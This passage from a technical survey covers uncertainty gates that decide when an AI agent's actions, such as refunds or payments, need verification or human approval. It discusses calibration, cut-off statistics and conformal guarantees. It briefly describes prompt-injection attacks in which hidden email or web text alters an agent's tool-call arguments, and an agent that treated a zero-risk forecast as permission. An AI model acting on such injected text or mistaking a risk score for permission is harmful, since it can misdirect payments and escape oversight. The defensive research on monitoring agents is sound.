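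Sampled actions can differ even when each is valid. For example, an agent may look up the customer's profile before or after the order. Oh and colleagues list this as an open problem, since the same high uncertainty score at a step may come from the agent's ignorance or from several valid next actions. Resampling only the calls that change data avoids many of these harmless disagreements, but the signal may still be weak. In the fixed-history test on airline tasks described earlier, the best score had an AUROC of only 0.59.

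Robotics researchers must also decide which differences matter, because two sampled movements are almost never identical. In *RoboVerify* (2026), a verifier compared candidate actions before the robot moved. It chose a candidate other than the first sample in 68.6% of 3,863 decisions, but the difference was substantive in only 25.2%. A difference counted as substantive if the gripper targets were more than 2 cm apart, or if the gripper action, arm or object differed. In 60% of those cases, the verifier rejected the first sample because it risked a collision, a drop or a broken constraint.

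A gate can also compare what the actions would lead to. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) samples three candidate movements from the same observation and history, and a separate model predicts what would follow from each. The robot executes the candidate whose predicted future is closest to the others, stops where the predictions start to diverge, and plans again. A refund gate could similarly apply each candidate call to a separate copy of the database and compare the changes.

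### Why the gate can't repeat the whole run

Repeating a full run in a live system could send a second email or use up the one return an order allows. Two runs may also differ because something changed between them, such as an item selling out, even though the agent was equally sure in both.

The other obstacle is the number of generations required. Taking five samples of the next action at each of 20 steps requires 100 generations. Continuing every sample to the end of the run would require 1,050 (5 × (20 + 19 + … + 1)), along with a simulated customer and simulated tools. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, considers even sampling only the next action too slow and expensive for interactive agents. That objection is weaker if the gate resamples only the actions that change data.

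Checking sampled actions can take much longer than sampling them. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot's model normally took a median of 0.68 seconds per decision. Choosing among sampled candidates at random took 0.69 seconds, choosing with a small trained verifier took 0.72, and choosing with GPT-6 took 7.4. A customer might not notice a seven-second delay before a refund, but that is too long for a robot arm to wait before each movement.

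### Matching the response to the action

The same uncertainty can call for different responses. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, choose the response m with the lowest estimated cost:

J(m) = γ(m) × p × c + λk(m) + μq(m)

Here p is the estimated probability that the action is wrong, c is the harm a wrong action would do, from 0 to 1, and γ(m) is the share of errors left after the response. The last two terms are penalties for using computation and people's time. The table applies the constants from their simulation (with λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.015) to three calls that each have a 20% chance of being wrong.

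| Call | Harm if wrong | Execute | Verify | Try in a sandbox | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.024 | – | – |
| Reversible edit | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.045 | – |
| Irreversible transfer | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.096 | – | 0.061 |

The choice with the lowest expected loss is to run the search, try the edit in a sandbox and have a person review the transfer. A gate that used only the 20% figure would treat all three the same way.

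In simulated runs of 20 actions, 14.8% of runs included a seriously harmful error when the gate ranked actions by uncertainty, and 7.0% did when it used this formula with the same amount of computing. Most of the improvement came from matching the response to whether the action was reversible; when the gate could only verify, the rate was 15.5%. Ranking actions by p × c did slightly better than the formula, at 5.8%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person instead of 8.7%. Zhang, Shen and colleagues assumed how well each response works, including that human approval removes 96% of errors. The simulation is therefore a comparison of allocation rules and can't be used to predict how much harm a real gate would prevent.

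### Reliable steps and unreliable runs

Good estimates for each action don't add up to a good estimate for the run. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed between 80% and 90% of the time. They reach 90% if they always fail on the same tasks, and 80% if they never do. If the failures are independent, the figure is 81%. Lin and colleagues give the general formula for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ:

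P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The range of possible success rates widens quickly as a run gets longer. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, all ten could succeed in anywhere from 0% to 90% of runs, with 35% the figure if the steps are independent.

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong chance that the whole run succeeds, even when each confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two steps depend on the same coin toss, and the agent correctly reports a confidence of 0.5 for each. The product is 0.25, but the true chance that both succeed is 0.5 if both need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other needs tails. The correct calculation multiplies the chance that each step succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. Even this assumes that one failed step makes the whole run fail, which is often false for agents that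 can retry a call.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks with a built-in planner that can show whether a step took the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would get that far without such a mistake, but 62% did. At 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. The predictions were too low because errors clustered in the same runs.

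Multiplying the confidence an agent reports at each step can instead overestimate the chance that the whole chain is correct. In chains of four unrelated questions, calibration error grew from 0.16 to 0.20 per step to 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain, mainly because the agent was slightly overconfident at every step.

The product may also rank runs well just because it reflects their length. When Matsnev replaced GPT-5.1's step confidences on ALFWorld with random numbers, their product still predicted success with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for the real confidences. Longer runs have smaller products and fail more often, so almost any numbers between 0 and 1 would have worked.

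### Stated confidence against the step number

A simpler approach is to ask the agent at every step how likely the whole run is to succeed. Lin and colleagues did this with four models. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each, while Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B attempted 134 ALFWorld games, several times each, in at most 50 steps. They compared the agents' estimates with those of a model that predicted success from the step number alone.

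On ALFWorld, the step number ranked runs much better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen and 0.77 against 0.29 for Llama. Llama stated higher confidence in runs that failed, so a gate that used its stated confidence would have done worse than one that ignored it. On HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked Gemini's runs better than the step number, which was no better than chance. For Qwen2.5-32B the two were close (0.59 and 0.56), and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A gate designer should therefore compare stated confidence with the step number on the agent's own tasks before relying on it.

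All four models became more overconfident as their runs went on. For each stage, the table shows the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate among runs that reached that stage.

| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.30 | +0.83 |

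The late Gemini figure is based on only 13 reports, but the pattern is the same in every row. This is partly because successful runs tend to finish early. When Qwen2.5-32B's HotpotQA runs ended after three steps, 77% succeeded, compared with two of the 15 that reached the six-step limit. An agent still searching at step six is probably going to fail, and its stated confidence doesn't drop enough to reflect this.

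Pooling all steps hides the late overconfidence, because early underconfidence offsets it. For Qwen2.5-32B, recalibrating on the pooled reports reduced overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. This matters for a gate on refunds, because an agent usually issues the refund near the end of the run.

Confidence in the single action gave little warning either. In ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the agents stated an average confidence of about 0.85 in the action at the first error. Only 10% of those runs succeeded with Qwen and 8% with Llama.

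### Whether stepping in would change the outcome

Suppose two customer-service runs each have an 80% chance of failing. In one, the agent has misread the policy but hasn't acted yet. In the other, the agent has already made the only return the order allows, on the wrong item. A gate based on the risk of failure would call a person in both cases, although the person could prevent the failure only in the first.

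Lin and colleagues argue that a gate should instead estimate the intervention advantage, an idea they take from Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*. For an intervention i after history h, it is

A(i, h) = E[U | intervene with i, h] − E[U | continue, h]

where U is the value of the outcome. Say that success is worth 1, failure 0 and a person's time 0.1. If a person would raise the first run's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.9, the advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the second run's chance stays at 0.2, the advantage is −0.1.

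Ordinary logs record only what happened after the action the agent took, so they can't show how the other options would have turned out. Zhang, Wan and colleagues therefore replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen point and tried every option from there: continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. They then trained two predictors with the same inputs and method, one to predict failure and the other to predict the value of handing over. Regret, the average value lost compared with the best option at each point, was 0.51 for the failure predictor and 0.09 for the handover predictor.

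Better calibration didn't help. Among points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best for 46% and quitting for 48%, and the two groups were mixed all along the risk scale. In a separate check, recalibration cut one confidence score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 without changing its regret.

The offline tests used an ideal expert, but the advantage remained in a live test on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the helper. A controller trained on the outcomes of intervening handed over 35% of runs and succeeded on 45%, while a gate triggered by predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, where intervening only meant having the same model check its answer and try again. The method also needs an environment that developers can rewind. A shop could approximate this for its database by using copies, but not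 for its customers.

An intervention can also spoil a run that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) expresses this as a simple condition. Let p be the chance that the run would fail, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it breaks. The intervention raises the success rate only if pr > (1 − p)d, which is the same as

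p > d / (r + d)

If an automatic critic rescues 30% of failing runs and breaks 10% of good ones, it helps only when the chance of failure is above 25%. In the paper's experiments, critics consistently made agents with high success rates worse, and gave weak agents gains of about one to three percentage points. If a human check never spoils a correct action, the designer only has to weigh its benefit against its cost and delay.

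### Missing details and when to ask

An agent can remove some uncertainty by asking a question or looking something up. A flight-booking agent that doesn't know the travel date should be uncertain at first and confident once the customer has answered. Oh and colleagues point out that most ways of adding up uncertainty over a run ignore this. A run in which the agent starts out uncertain and asks a good clarifying question may get a higher uncertainty total than one in which it guesses the date and never checks.

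Resampling can't supply a missing date. The samples may give different dates, which at least reveals the problem, or they may all give the same default, such as the coming Friday. The right response depends on who has the information. If the customer has two cards and hasn't said which one to refund, the agent should ask. If the agent doesn't know the order number, it should search the customer's record, since the customer may not know it either.

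An agent can choose a question by its expected information gain, the average drop in entropy that the answer would bring. If the travel date is equally likely to be any of four days, the entropy is two bits, and asking for the date removes both. Asking whether the customer prefers the first two days or the last two removes one, and asking about seats removes none. Lin and colleagues describe a rule of this kind, in which the agent asks only if the gain outweighs the burden on the user.

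To test whether agents can recognise an incomplete request, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in WebShop and ALFWorld, for example by cutting "black" and "leather" from a shopping request. At each step, five models, including GPT-5.1 and GLM-4.7, separately rated their confidence in the action and how incomplete the request was, from 0 to 1. If the incompleteness rating was at least 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification. It then received the full request if details had been removed.

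Matsnev scored the agents by F1, which combines the share of their questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests they caught. Separating the two ratings gave a higher F1 than a single confidence score for all five models on WebShop and four of the five on ALFWorld, by about 0.28 on average.

The absolute results were much less impressive. F1 averaged 0.46 on WebShop and 0.68 on ALFWorld. An agent that asked about every task would score 0.67, because half the requests were incomplete. On WebShop the models made the right decision about asking only 49% of the time on average, which is about chance. GPT-5.1 caught 10% of the incomplete requests there and 48% on ALFWorld, where it rarely asked unnecessarily. Agents apparently find it easier to notice that a household instruction lacks an object or a place than that a shopper probably has a colour in mind.

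For required details, a fixed rule is safer than the agent's judgment. A booking tool can refuse any call whose date doesn't appear in the customer's messages. The agent's own rating is then needed only for preferences that no one thought to list.

### How an early doubt disappears

When an agent resamples its next action from one history, every sample is based on the same mistakes and the same earlier guesses, which the agent now treats as settled. Suppose a customer has two recent orders and doesn't say which one arrived damaged. The agent picks order A with probability 0.6 and order B with probability 0.4, and writes "the damaged order is A" in its notes. When it reaches the refund ten steps later, all five resampled calls refund order A. The agreement score is 1, although the choice of order was little better than a guess.

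Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe how an agent's uncertainty is lost when it sends a search query. In one case the agent gives three possible queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, for an entropy of 0.33 bits. In another it gives them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, for an entropy of 1.58 bits. If the agent sends the most likely query, the search engine and every later step receive the same text in both cases. A complete tool call or a neatly filled-in field can then look more reliable than the decision behind it.

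The researchers also tested ways to pass information about a model's uncertainty to later steps. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, used web search to answer each HotpotQA question 20 times, and the researchers labelled each question by the semantic entropy of its answers. They then tried to predict that label from the final answer alone, and from the answer together with a numerical score, a written description of the uncertainty, or the model's hidden states. Adding the hidden states worked best. This shows that the hidden states retain information about the uncertainty, but not that a later step would make better decisions with it.

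A remedy that takes less compute is to measure agreement when the agent first commits to a value and store the result with that value. The gate would record that only 60% of the samples gave order A, and use that figure when a refund depends on the order number.

Whether the agent should see the score is less clear. In Matsnev's experiments, writing past confidence into the agent's history made it somewhat better at asking for clarification, but average task success fell from 28.6% to 27.8%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) records a worse effect, in which an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation for a publication. In another case, after receiving zero-risk advice, an agent repeated a filing it had already prepared. Keeping the scores in the gate's own records prevents the agent from mistaking them for permission.

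## Setting the threshold

The gate decides whether to permit an action by comparing its score with a cut-off. If the designer can measure the harm of an error and the burden of a check on a common scale, those values determine the cut-off. Otherwise, the designer chooses an acceptable error rate and looks for a cut-off that meets it on labelled past actions.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, h the cost of letting a wrong action through, and s the cost of stopping the action for a check, including the customer's wait. Allowing the action costs p × h on average. Stopping it costs s, provided that the check always finds the error. The gate should therefore allow the action when

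p × h < s, which is the same as p < s / h

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, trace this rule to work by Chow in 1970. With a $4 check, it gives very different cut-offs for different actions:

| Action | Cost if wrong | Allow if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|
| Database read | $0.05 | Any value, since a check costs more than the error |
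| Reversible edit | $10 | 40% |
| Refund | $54 | 7.4% |
| Irreversible payment | $5,000 | 0.08% |

An agent with a 5% chance of being wrong may go ahead with the refund but not with the payment. A read that could expose private data would need to be assigned a cost much higher than five cents.

The rule applies to each action, not to the average of those allowed. Take the earlier example of 1,000 actions, 50 of them wrong, and suppose that the errors spread over the uncertainty ranking like this:

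| Position, from least to most uncertain | Wrong | Error rate | Average cost of allowing one, at $54 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| 301–500 | 3 | 1.5% | $0.81 |
| 501–700 | 4 | 2% | $1.08 |
| 701–800 | 5 | 5% | $2.70 |
| 801–900 | 8 | 8% | $4.32 |
| 901–1,000 | 30 | 30% | $16.20 |

The earlier gate allowed the first 900 actions, at a total cost of $1,480. Actions 801 to 900 cost more to allow than to check, so checking them too reduces the total to $1,448. If an error cost $500, the cut-off would be 0.8%, and the gate should allow only the first 300 actions. The total would then be $2,800, compared with $4,000 for checking everything.

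The gate can apply the rule without an accurate probability for every action, as long as it can determine which side of the cut-off the probability is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a classifier that should answer when its chance of being right is above 0.8, whether that chance is 0.88 or 0.96. The designer can therefore use any score that ranks actions by risk, after finding the score at which the error rate crosses s / h.

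Franc and colleagues prove that the best gate has the same form whether the designer sets penalties, a target error rate or a target coverage. It allows actions below some level of risk and stops those above it.

### Counting errors among the allowed actions

To choose a cut-off for a target error rate, the designer collects past actions, labels each one right or wrong, and computes its score. For each candidate cut-off, the designer counts the n actions that the gate would have allowed and the k wrong ones among them. The observed rate k/n is not enough, because it may be low by luck. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound U allows for this. It is the solution of

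Σ C(n, j) Uʲ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

If the true error rate were U, a sample of n actions would contain k or fewer errors with probability δ. With δ = 0.05, the designer can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most U. For the 1,000 actions, the bounds are:

| Actions allowed | Wrong | Observed rate | Upper bound, one cut-off tested | Upper bound, six cut-offs sharing the 5% |
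|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 500 | 3 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 700 | 7 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| 800 | 12 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| 900 | 20 | 2.2% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 6.3% | 6.9% |

If the target error rate is 2.5%, the gate could allow 900 actions based on the observed rates, but the most permissive cut-off that meets the target under the upper bounds in the fourth column allows 800. The bounds also weaken the case for skipping checks when an error costs $500. The first 300 actions contained no errors, but their true error rate could be as high as 1.0%, above the 0.8% limit for skipping checks.

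Geifman and El-Yaniv used this bound to set cut-offs for image classifiers. On a standard set of small images, they asked for an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence. Their classifier classified 85% of the test images and was wrong on 1.5% of those.

### Why every extra cut-off uses up confidence

Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being below the true error rate. A designer who tried 20 cut-offs, each on a separate set of cases, would have up to a 64% chance of getting at least one bound that was too low. If the cut-offs are tested on the same cases, their results overlap heavily, so the chance is smaller, but it can still be well above 5%. Choosing the most permissive cut-off that passes also favours those whose measured error rate was low by chance.

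The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of cut-offs. In the last column of the table, each of the six bounds has a 0.83% chance of failing, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%. The cut-off that allows 800 actions now misses the 2.5% target, so the designer has to use the one that allows 700. Geifman and El-Yaniv need a smaller correction because they search by repeatedly halving the range of possible cut-offs, which takes only 13 tests with 5,000 labelled cases.

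Testing in a fixed order avoids the penalty. The designer starts with the strictest cut-off, gives each test the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. In the example, the first four cut-offs pass, the fifth fails, and the gate allows 800 actions. This works because the designer can accept a bad cut-off only if the first bad one passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any order chosen without looking at the calibration data, the labelled cases used to set the cut-off.

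In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) test 100 cut-offs for each group of questions and keep the most permissive one that passes. They correct for the number of groups but not for the number of cut-offs. This would be sound if loosening the gate could only raise the error rate among allowed cases, but that rate can also fall, so their stated confidence may be too high.

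### How many cases a rare error requires

When none of the n allowed actions is wrong, the equation for the bound reduces to (1 − U)ⁿ = δ. At 95% confidence, it takes 299 allowed actions without an error to support an error rate below 1%, and 2,995 to support a rate below 0.1%. One error raises the first number to 473, and two errors raise it to 628. Thirty allowed actions without an error support only an error rate below 9.5%.

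These numbers are for allowed actions only. If the gate allows 60% of what the agent proposes, the designer has to label about 500 actions to get 299 allowed ones. At $4 a label, labeling 2,995 allowed actions would cost about $12,000, plus the cost of labeling the actions that the gate stopped.

A gate's true error rate also has to be well below the target for the gate to be likely to pass. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the 1% target, the gate has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 actions without an error. For the $5,000 payment, even showing that the average error rate is below the 0.08% cut-off would take 3,744 payments without an error.

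The most dangerous actions may be too rare to test. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) studied attacks in which hidden text in an email or web page changes part of an agent's tool call, such as the account to be paid. The goal was to set separate limits for different kinds of argument, but runs by six models contained only about 91 arguments containing a password or other credential, enough to support a limit of about 3% but not 1%.

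### An average guarantee and a probable one

Methods that test cut-offs against an upper bound belong to a family called learn-then-test. In the original paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues define the guarantee as

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Here λ̂ is the chosen cut-off, R(λ̂) is its true error rate and α is the target. The probability is over the draw of the calibration cases. If many teams each calibrated a gate on their own sample with δ = 0.05, we would expect at most 5% of the gates to have an error rate above the target.

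Conformal risk control gives a different guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bound the expected loss on the next case. For a gate, the loss L can be 1 if an action is both wrong and allowed, and 0 otherwise. The method picks the most permissive cut-off λ that satisfies

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next action as if it were an error. The guarantee is then

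E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states explicitly that this expectation is over both the calibration data and the new case. An average of 2% could mean that half of all calibration samples produce a gate that lets errors through 1% of the time, and the other half produce one that does so 3% of the time. A team that calibrates once won't know which gate it has. Learn-then-test is therefore safer for irreversible actions, but it needs more data. If the calibration cases contain no errors, learn-then-test needs 299 of them to meet a 1% target, while conformal risk control needs 99.

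The denominators also differ, because conformal risk control measures errors as a share of all proposed actions, not just the allowed ones. With the 1,000 actions and a target of 2.5%, it would choose the cut-off that allows 900, since (20 + 1)/1,001 is 2.1%. The error rate among the allowed actions, which matters more to a customer whose refund went through, could still be above the target.

The 2022 theorem doesn't cover the error rate among allowed actions, because it requires a loss that never rises as the gate gets stricter. If one of 100 allowed actions is wrong and a stricter gate stops a correct one, the error rate rises from 1/100 to 1/99. Without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to losses that can rise by adding a correction for how much the cut-off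 moves when one calibration case is left out. On a large image dataset with 1,000 calibration cases, the estimated correction was 0.6 percentage points, and learn-then-test was much more conservative. However, the estimate comes from resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos has not proved that it is reliable.

Salem and colleagues mix up the names, attributing a bound of the learn-then-test kind to the conformal risk control paper, which proves only the bound on the expectation. A designer who reads that a gate has "conformal" guarantees should check which kind it has.

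Conformal risk control assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping a calibration case with a future one would not change their joint distribution. Learn-then-test makes the somewhat stronger assumption that the cases are independent draws from the same source. A change in tasks, users or tools can break both assumptions. So can counting several actions from one conversation as separate cases, because they may all be wrong for the same reason. Rahman and colleagues suggest using one randomly chosen argument per run, or counting a run as a failure if any of its arguments fails. When early steps affect later ones, a designer can calibrate on whole runs, as *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does for robots that ask for help.

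### The price of a weak score

A cut-off chosen on labelled cases does not need a calibrated confidence score. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound assumes nothing about the score's numerical values and holds even if the score ranks badly. Lin and colleagues write that a gating rule requires a calibrated confidence estimate, which is hard to get when agents use tools. That requirement does apply to a gate that compares the agent's stated probability directly with s / h.

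A bad ranking costs coverage instead. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum that any gate must stop. If the agent is wrong at a rate μ and the target among allowed actions is α, with μ above α, then

share stopped ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

If 5% of an agent's actions are wrong, a gate must stop at least 4% of them to bring the error rate among the remaining actions down to 1%. A gate achieves this minimum only if every action it stops is wrong. If the gate's score carries no information about which actions are wrong, the error rate stays at 5% at every cut-off, so the gate can meet the target only by stopping everything.

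Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets from 5 to 20%, and found an acceptable cut-off in only 80 of them, even with the most effective of three bounds. Agreement between samples was the best score on seven of the eight datasets, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.82, but the models' error rates on those datasets averaged between 33 and 80%. On the eighth, which involved extracting data into a fixed format, the error rate was 3%, and the gate could often meet its target without stopping anything.

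Rahman and colleagues measured the same trade-off on tool calls. When attackers disguised the text they had inserted, one of the scores for detecting altered arguments had an AUROC of 0.39, worse than guessing. After recalibration, altered values that got past the gate still made up only 0.04% of all recipients, accounts and similar targets, below the 2% limit, but the gate blocked or changed 84% of the harmless arguments. A better score, which compared each call with one from a run without the attack, reduced that share to 38%.

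*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) separates safety from usefulness. It first finds the cut-offs that meet the risk target, then chooses among them based on how many cases each would send for review.

### Averages over unequal actions

A 1% guarantee limits the average error rate over cases, so an individual allowed action can have more than a 1% chance of being wrong. If 900 allowed actions each have a 0.5% chance of being wrong and another 100 have a 5% chance, the average is 0.95%, which is within the guarantee. All 1,000 may proceed, including any $5,000 payments among the 100 riskier actions.

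Rahman and colleagues show that a gate can stay within its overall limit and still fail on the arguments that set an action's target. Recipients, accounts and similar targets made up about 12% of the arguments in their data. If every violation fell on those arguments, an overall limit of 1% would permit a rate of about 8% among them. On one benchmark, a gate with an overall limit of 10% had an actual violation rate of 2.9%, yet it allowed every target that an attacker had altered.

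Their remedy is a separate cut-off and limit for each kind of argument. This kept violations on targets between 0 and 0.3% for all six models, below the 1% limit. But the agents completed only 9 to 15% of their tasks, compared with 24 to 34% under a single cut-off based on the average. For a refund agent, the natural way to group cases is by type of action and amount, and each group needs enough labelled cases.

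### Ties between actions

The score also limits the possible cut-offs. With three samples, agreement can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the strictest gate requires all three to match. In Mehta's experiment, 12 to 13% of unanimous answers from the three better models were wrong, so no cut-off on that score could have met a 1% target, however many labelled questions were available. The experiment's 200 questions also leave the error rate uncertain. If GPT-5 answered 110 of them unanimously and 13 of those answers were wrong, the upper bound on its error rate for unanimous answers would be 18%.

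Ties can force a gate to be stricter than necessary. Suppose all three samples agree on 600 actions, of which 3 are wrong, and two of the three agree on another 250, of which 20 are wrong. The target is 2%. Allowing only the unanimous actions gives an error rate of 0.5%, while allowing both groups gives 2.7%. Franc and colleagues show that the best solution is to allow a random share τ of the tied group. Here τ is the solution of

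(3 + 20τ) / (600 + 250τ) = 0.02

which is 0.6. The gate would allow 150 of the 250 split cases, and on average 15 of the 750 allowed actions would be wrong. (A designer would still have to allow for sampling error with an upper bound.)

A shop may find it hard to explain why it approved one refund at random and held up another just like it. A second score, such as the sequence probability or the amount of money at stake, breaks ties better, as long as the designer fixes the order before looking at the labels. It can also separate the unanimous actions, which random selection can't do, and so allow a stricter cut-off. Angelopoulos's 2026 extension requires some tie-breaker because its proof for selective prediction assumes that no two cases have the same score.

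## What preference training and reinforcement learning do to the signals

An agreement score would be easiest to use if it matched the probability of being right, so that refunds proposed in 70% of samples would be right 70% of the time. Models trained only to predict text come close to this on short questions. But agents run on models that have also had post-training, which often pushes agreement well above accuracy.

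### How predicting text can calibrate answers

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) calls a model semantically calibrated if how often its sampled answers agree matches how often they are correct, counting answers with the same meaning as agreeing. Next-token training doesn't aim for this. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next, so it never compares whole answers or groups them by meaning.

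Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7, counting all its wordings together, and that answer is right 60% of the time. The part of the average loss that depends on this choice is

−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696

If the model scaled down every wording of its favourite answer until they totalled 0.6, and scaled up everything else to match, the loss would fall to

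−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673

An overconfident or underconfident model can reduce its loss with a simple adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any rule used to group the answers, a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss.

The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that training on text makes any improvement that is easy to learn. The model must also be able to estimate, before it writes the first token, roughly how likely it is to give each answer, because the adjustment has to begin there. It doesn't need to identify the right answer. This estimate is easy for "What is the capital of France?", but on a long mathematics problem a model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps. The theory therefore doesn't predict calibration for answers that follow written reasoning.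 It also doesn't predict calibration after training on a reward, because the argument depends on the next-token loss.

### Base models, tuned models and written reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from four families (Qwen, Llama, Mistral and one of Google's), in both base and post-trained "instruct" versions. The models answered grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, harder problems from OpenMathInstruct-2, trivia from TriviaQA, and factual questions from SimpleQA, a set chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the most common answer's share of the 50 with how often that answer was right.

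| | A word or phrase | A full sentence | Written reasoning (mathematics only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always calibrated | Nearly always calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruct | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on the harder problems |

Among the base models that answered directly, small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones. This differs from the 2022 multiple-choice experiments, where calibration improved with size.

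The instruct models had been through several kinds of training, so the table can't show which kind was responsible. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B helps separate their effects. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses, still with the next-token loss, were both better calibrated than a version that had also been through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely than the other. It doesn't sample answers and reward them, so this comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning.

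Written reasoning made the base models underconfident because their samples reached the right answer more often than any other, but not consistently. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, even when only a modest share of the samples gave it. A gate that treated this share as the probability of being right would block many correct answers.

To test whether models need to anticipate their own answers, the researchers added a small set of weights to each of five Qwen base models and trained them to produce the distribution of the model's final answers directly from the question, without reasoning. Where this was easy to learn, the original model tended to be well calibrated, as the theory predicts.

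Most agents are far from the favourable case because they run on post-trained models and reason before they act. The theory also applies only to questions like those in the training text, and an unusual shop's refund cases may differ from those.

### From 60% belief to near-total agreement

Suppose an agent must refund either card A or card B, and the records leave it unclear which. Across many cases that the agent can't tell apart, A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. Let q be the probability that the agent chooses A. If it earns 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is

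0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

Suppose action A is right in 60% of cases and action B in the other 40%, the agent can't tell these cases apart, and a right action earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is highest, at 0.6, when the agent always chooses A. If it chooses A in only 60% of samples, the average falls to 0.52. Reward training therefore favours an agent whose samples agree 100% of the time but are right only 60% of the time. The next-token loss would instead be lowest when the agent chooses A in 60% of samples.

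Developers often limit this effect by penalising the model for moving away from where it started. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, give the usual objective:

expected reward − λ × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For each answer y with expected reward r(y), the best new probability is proportional to the starting probability times exp(r(y)/λ). If the starting model chose A with probability 0.6 and λ is 0.1, the new odds of A against B are

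(0.6 / 0.4) × exp((0.6 − 0.4) / 0.1) = 1.5 × e² ≈ 11.1

and q is 0.917. Agreement is still 92%, although the agent's accuracy is only 58%. A penalty ten times as strong would hold agreement at 65%, and one half as strong would let it reach 99%. The training has improved the agent, whose accuracy was 52% before, while making its agreement misleading as a probability.

### When the ranking survives

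A gate needs a good ranking more than it needs calibration, and the ranking may survive this kind of training. If an agent's belief in the better of two answers is p, the same calculation gives

new odds = p / (1 − p) × exp((2p − 1) / λ)

This rises with p, so cases that were more certain before training are still more certain afterwards. With exact probabilities, the AUROC would not change. But an agreement score comes from a handful of samples, and after training most of them match:

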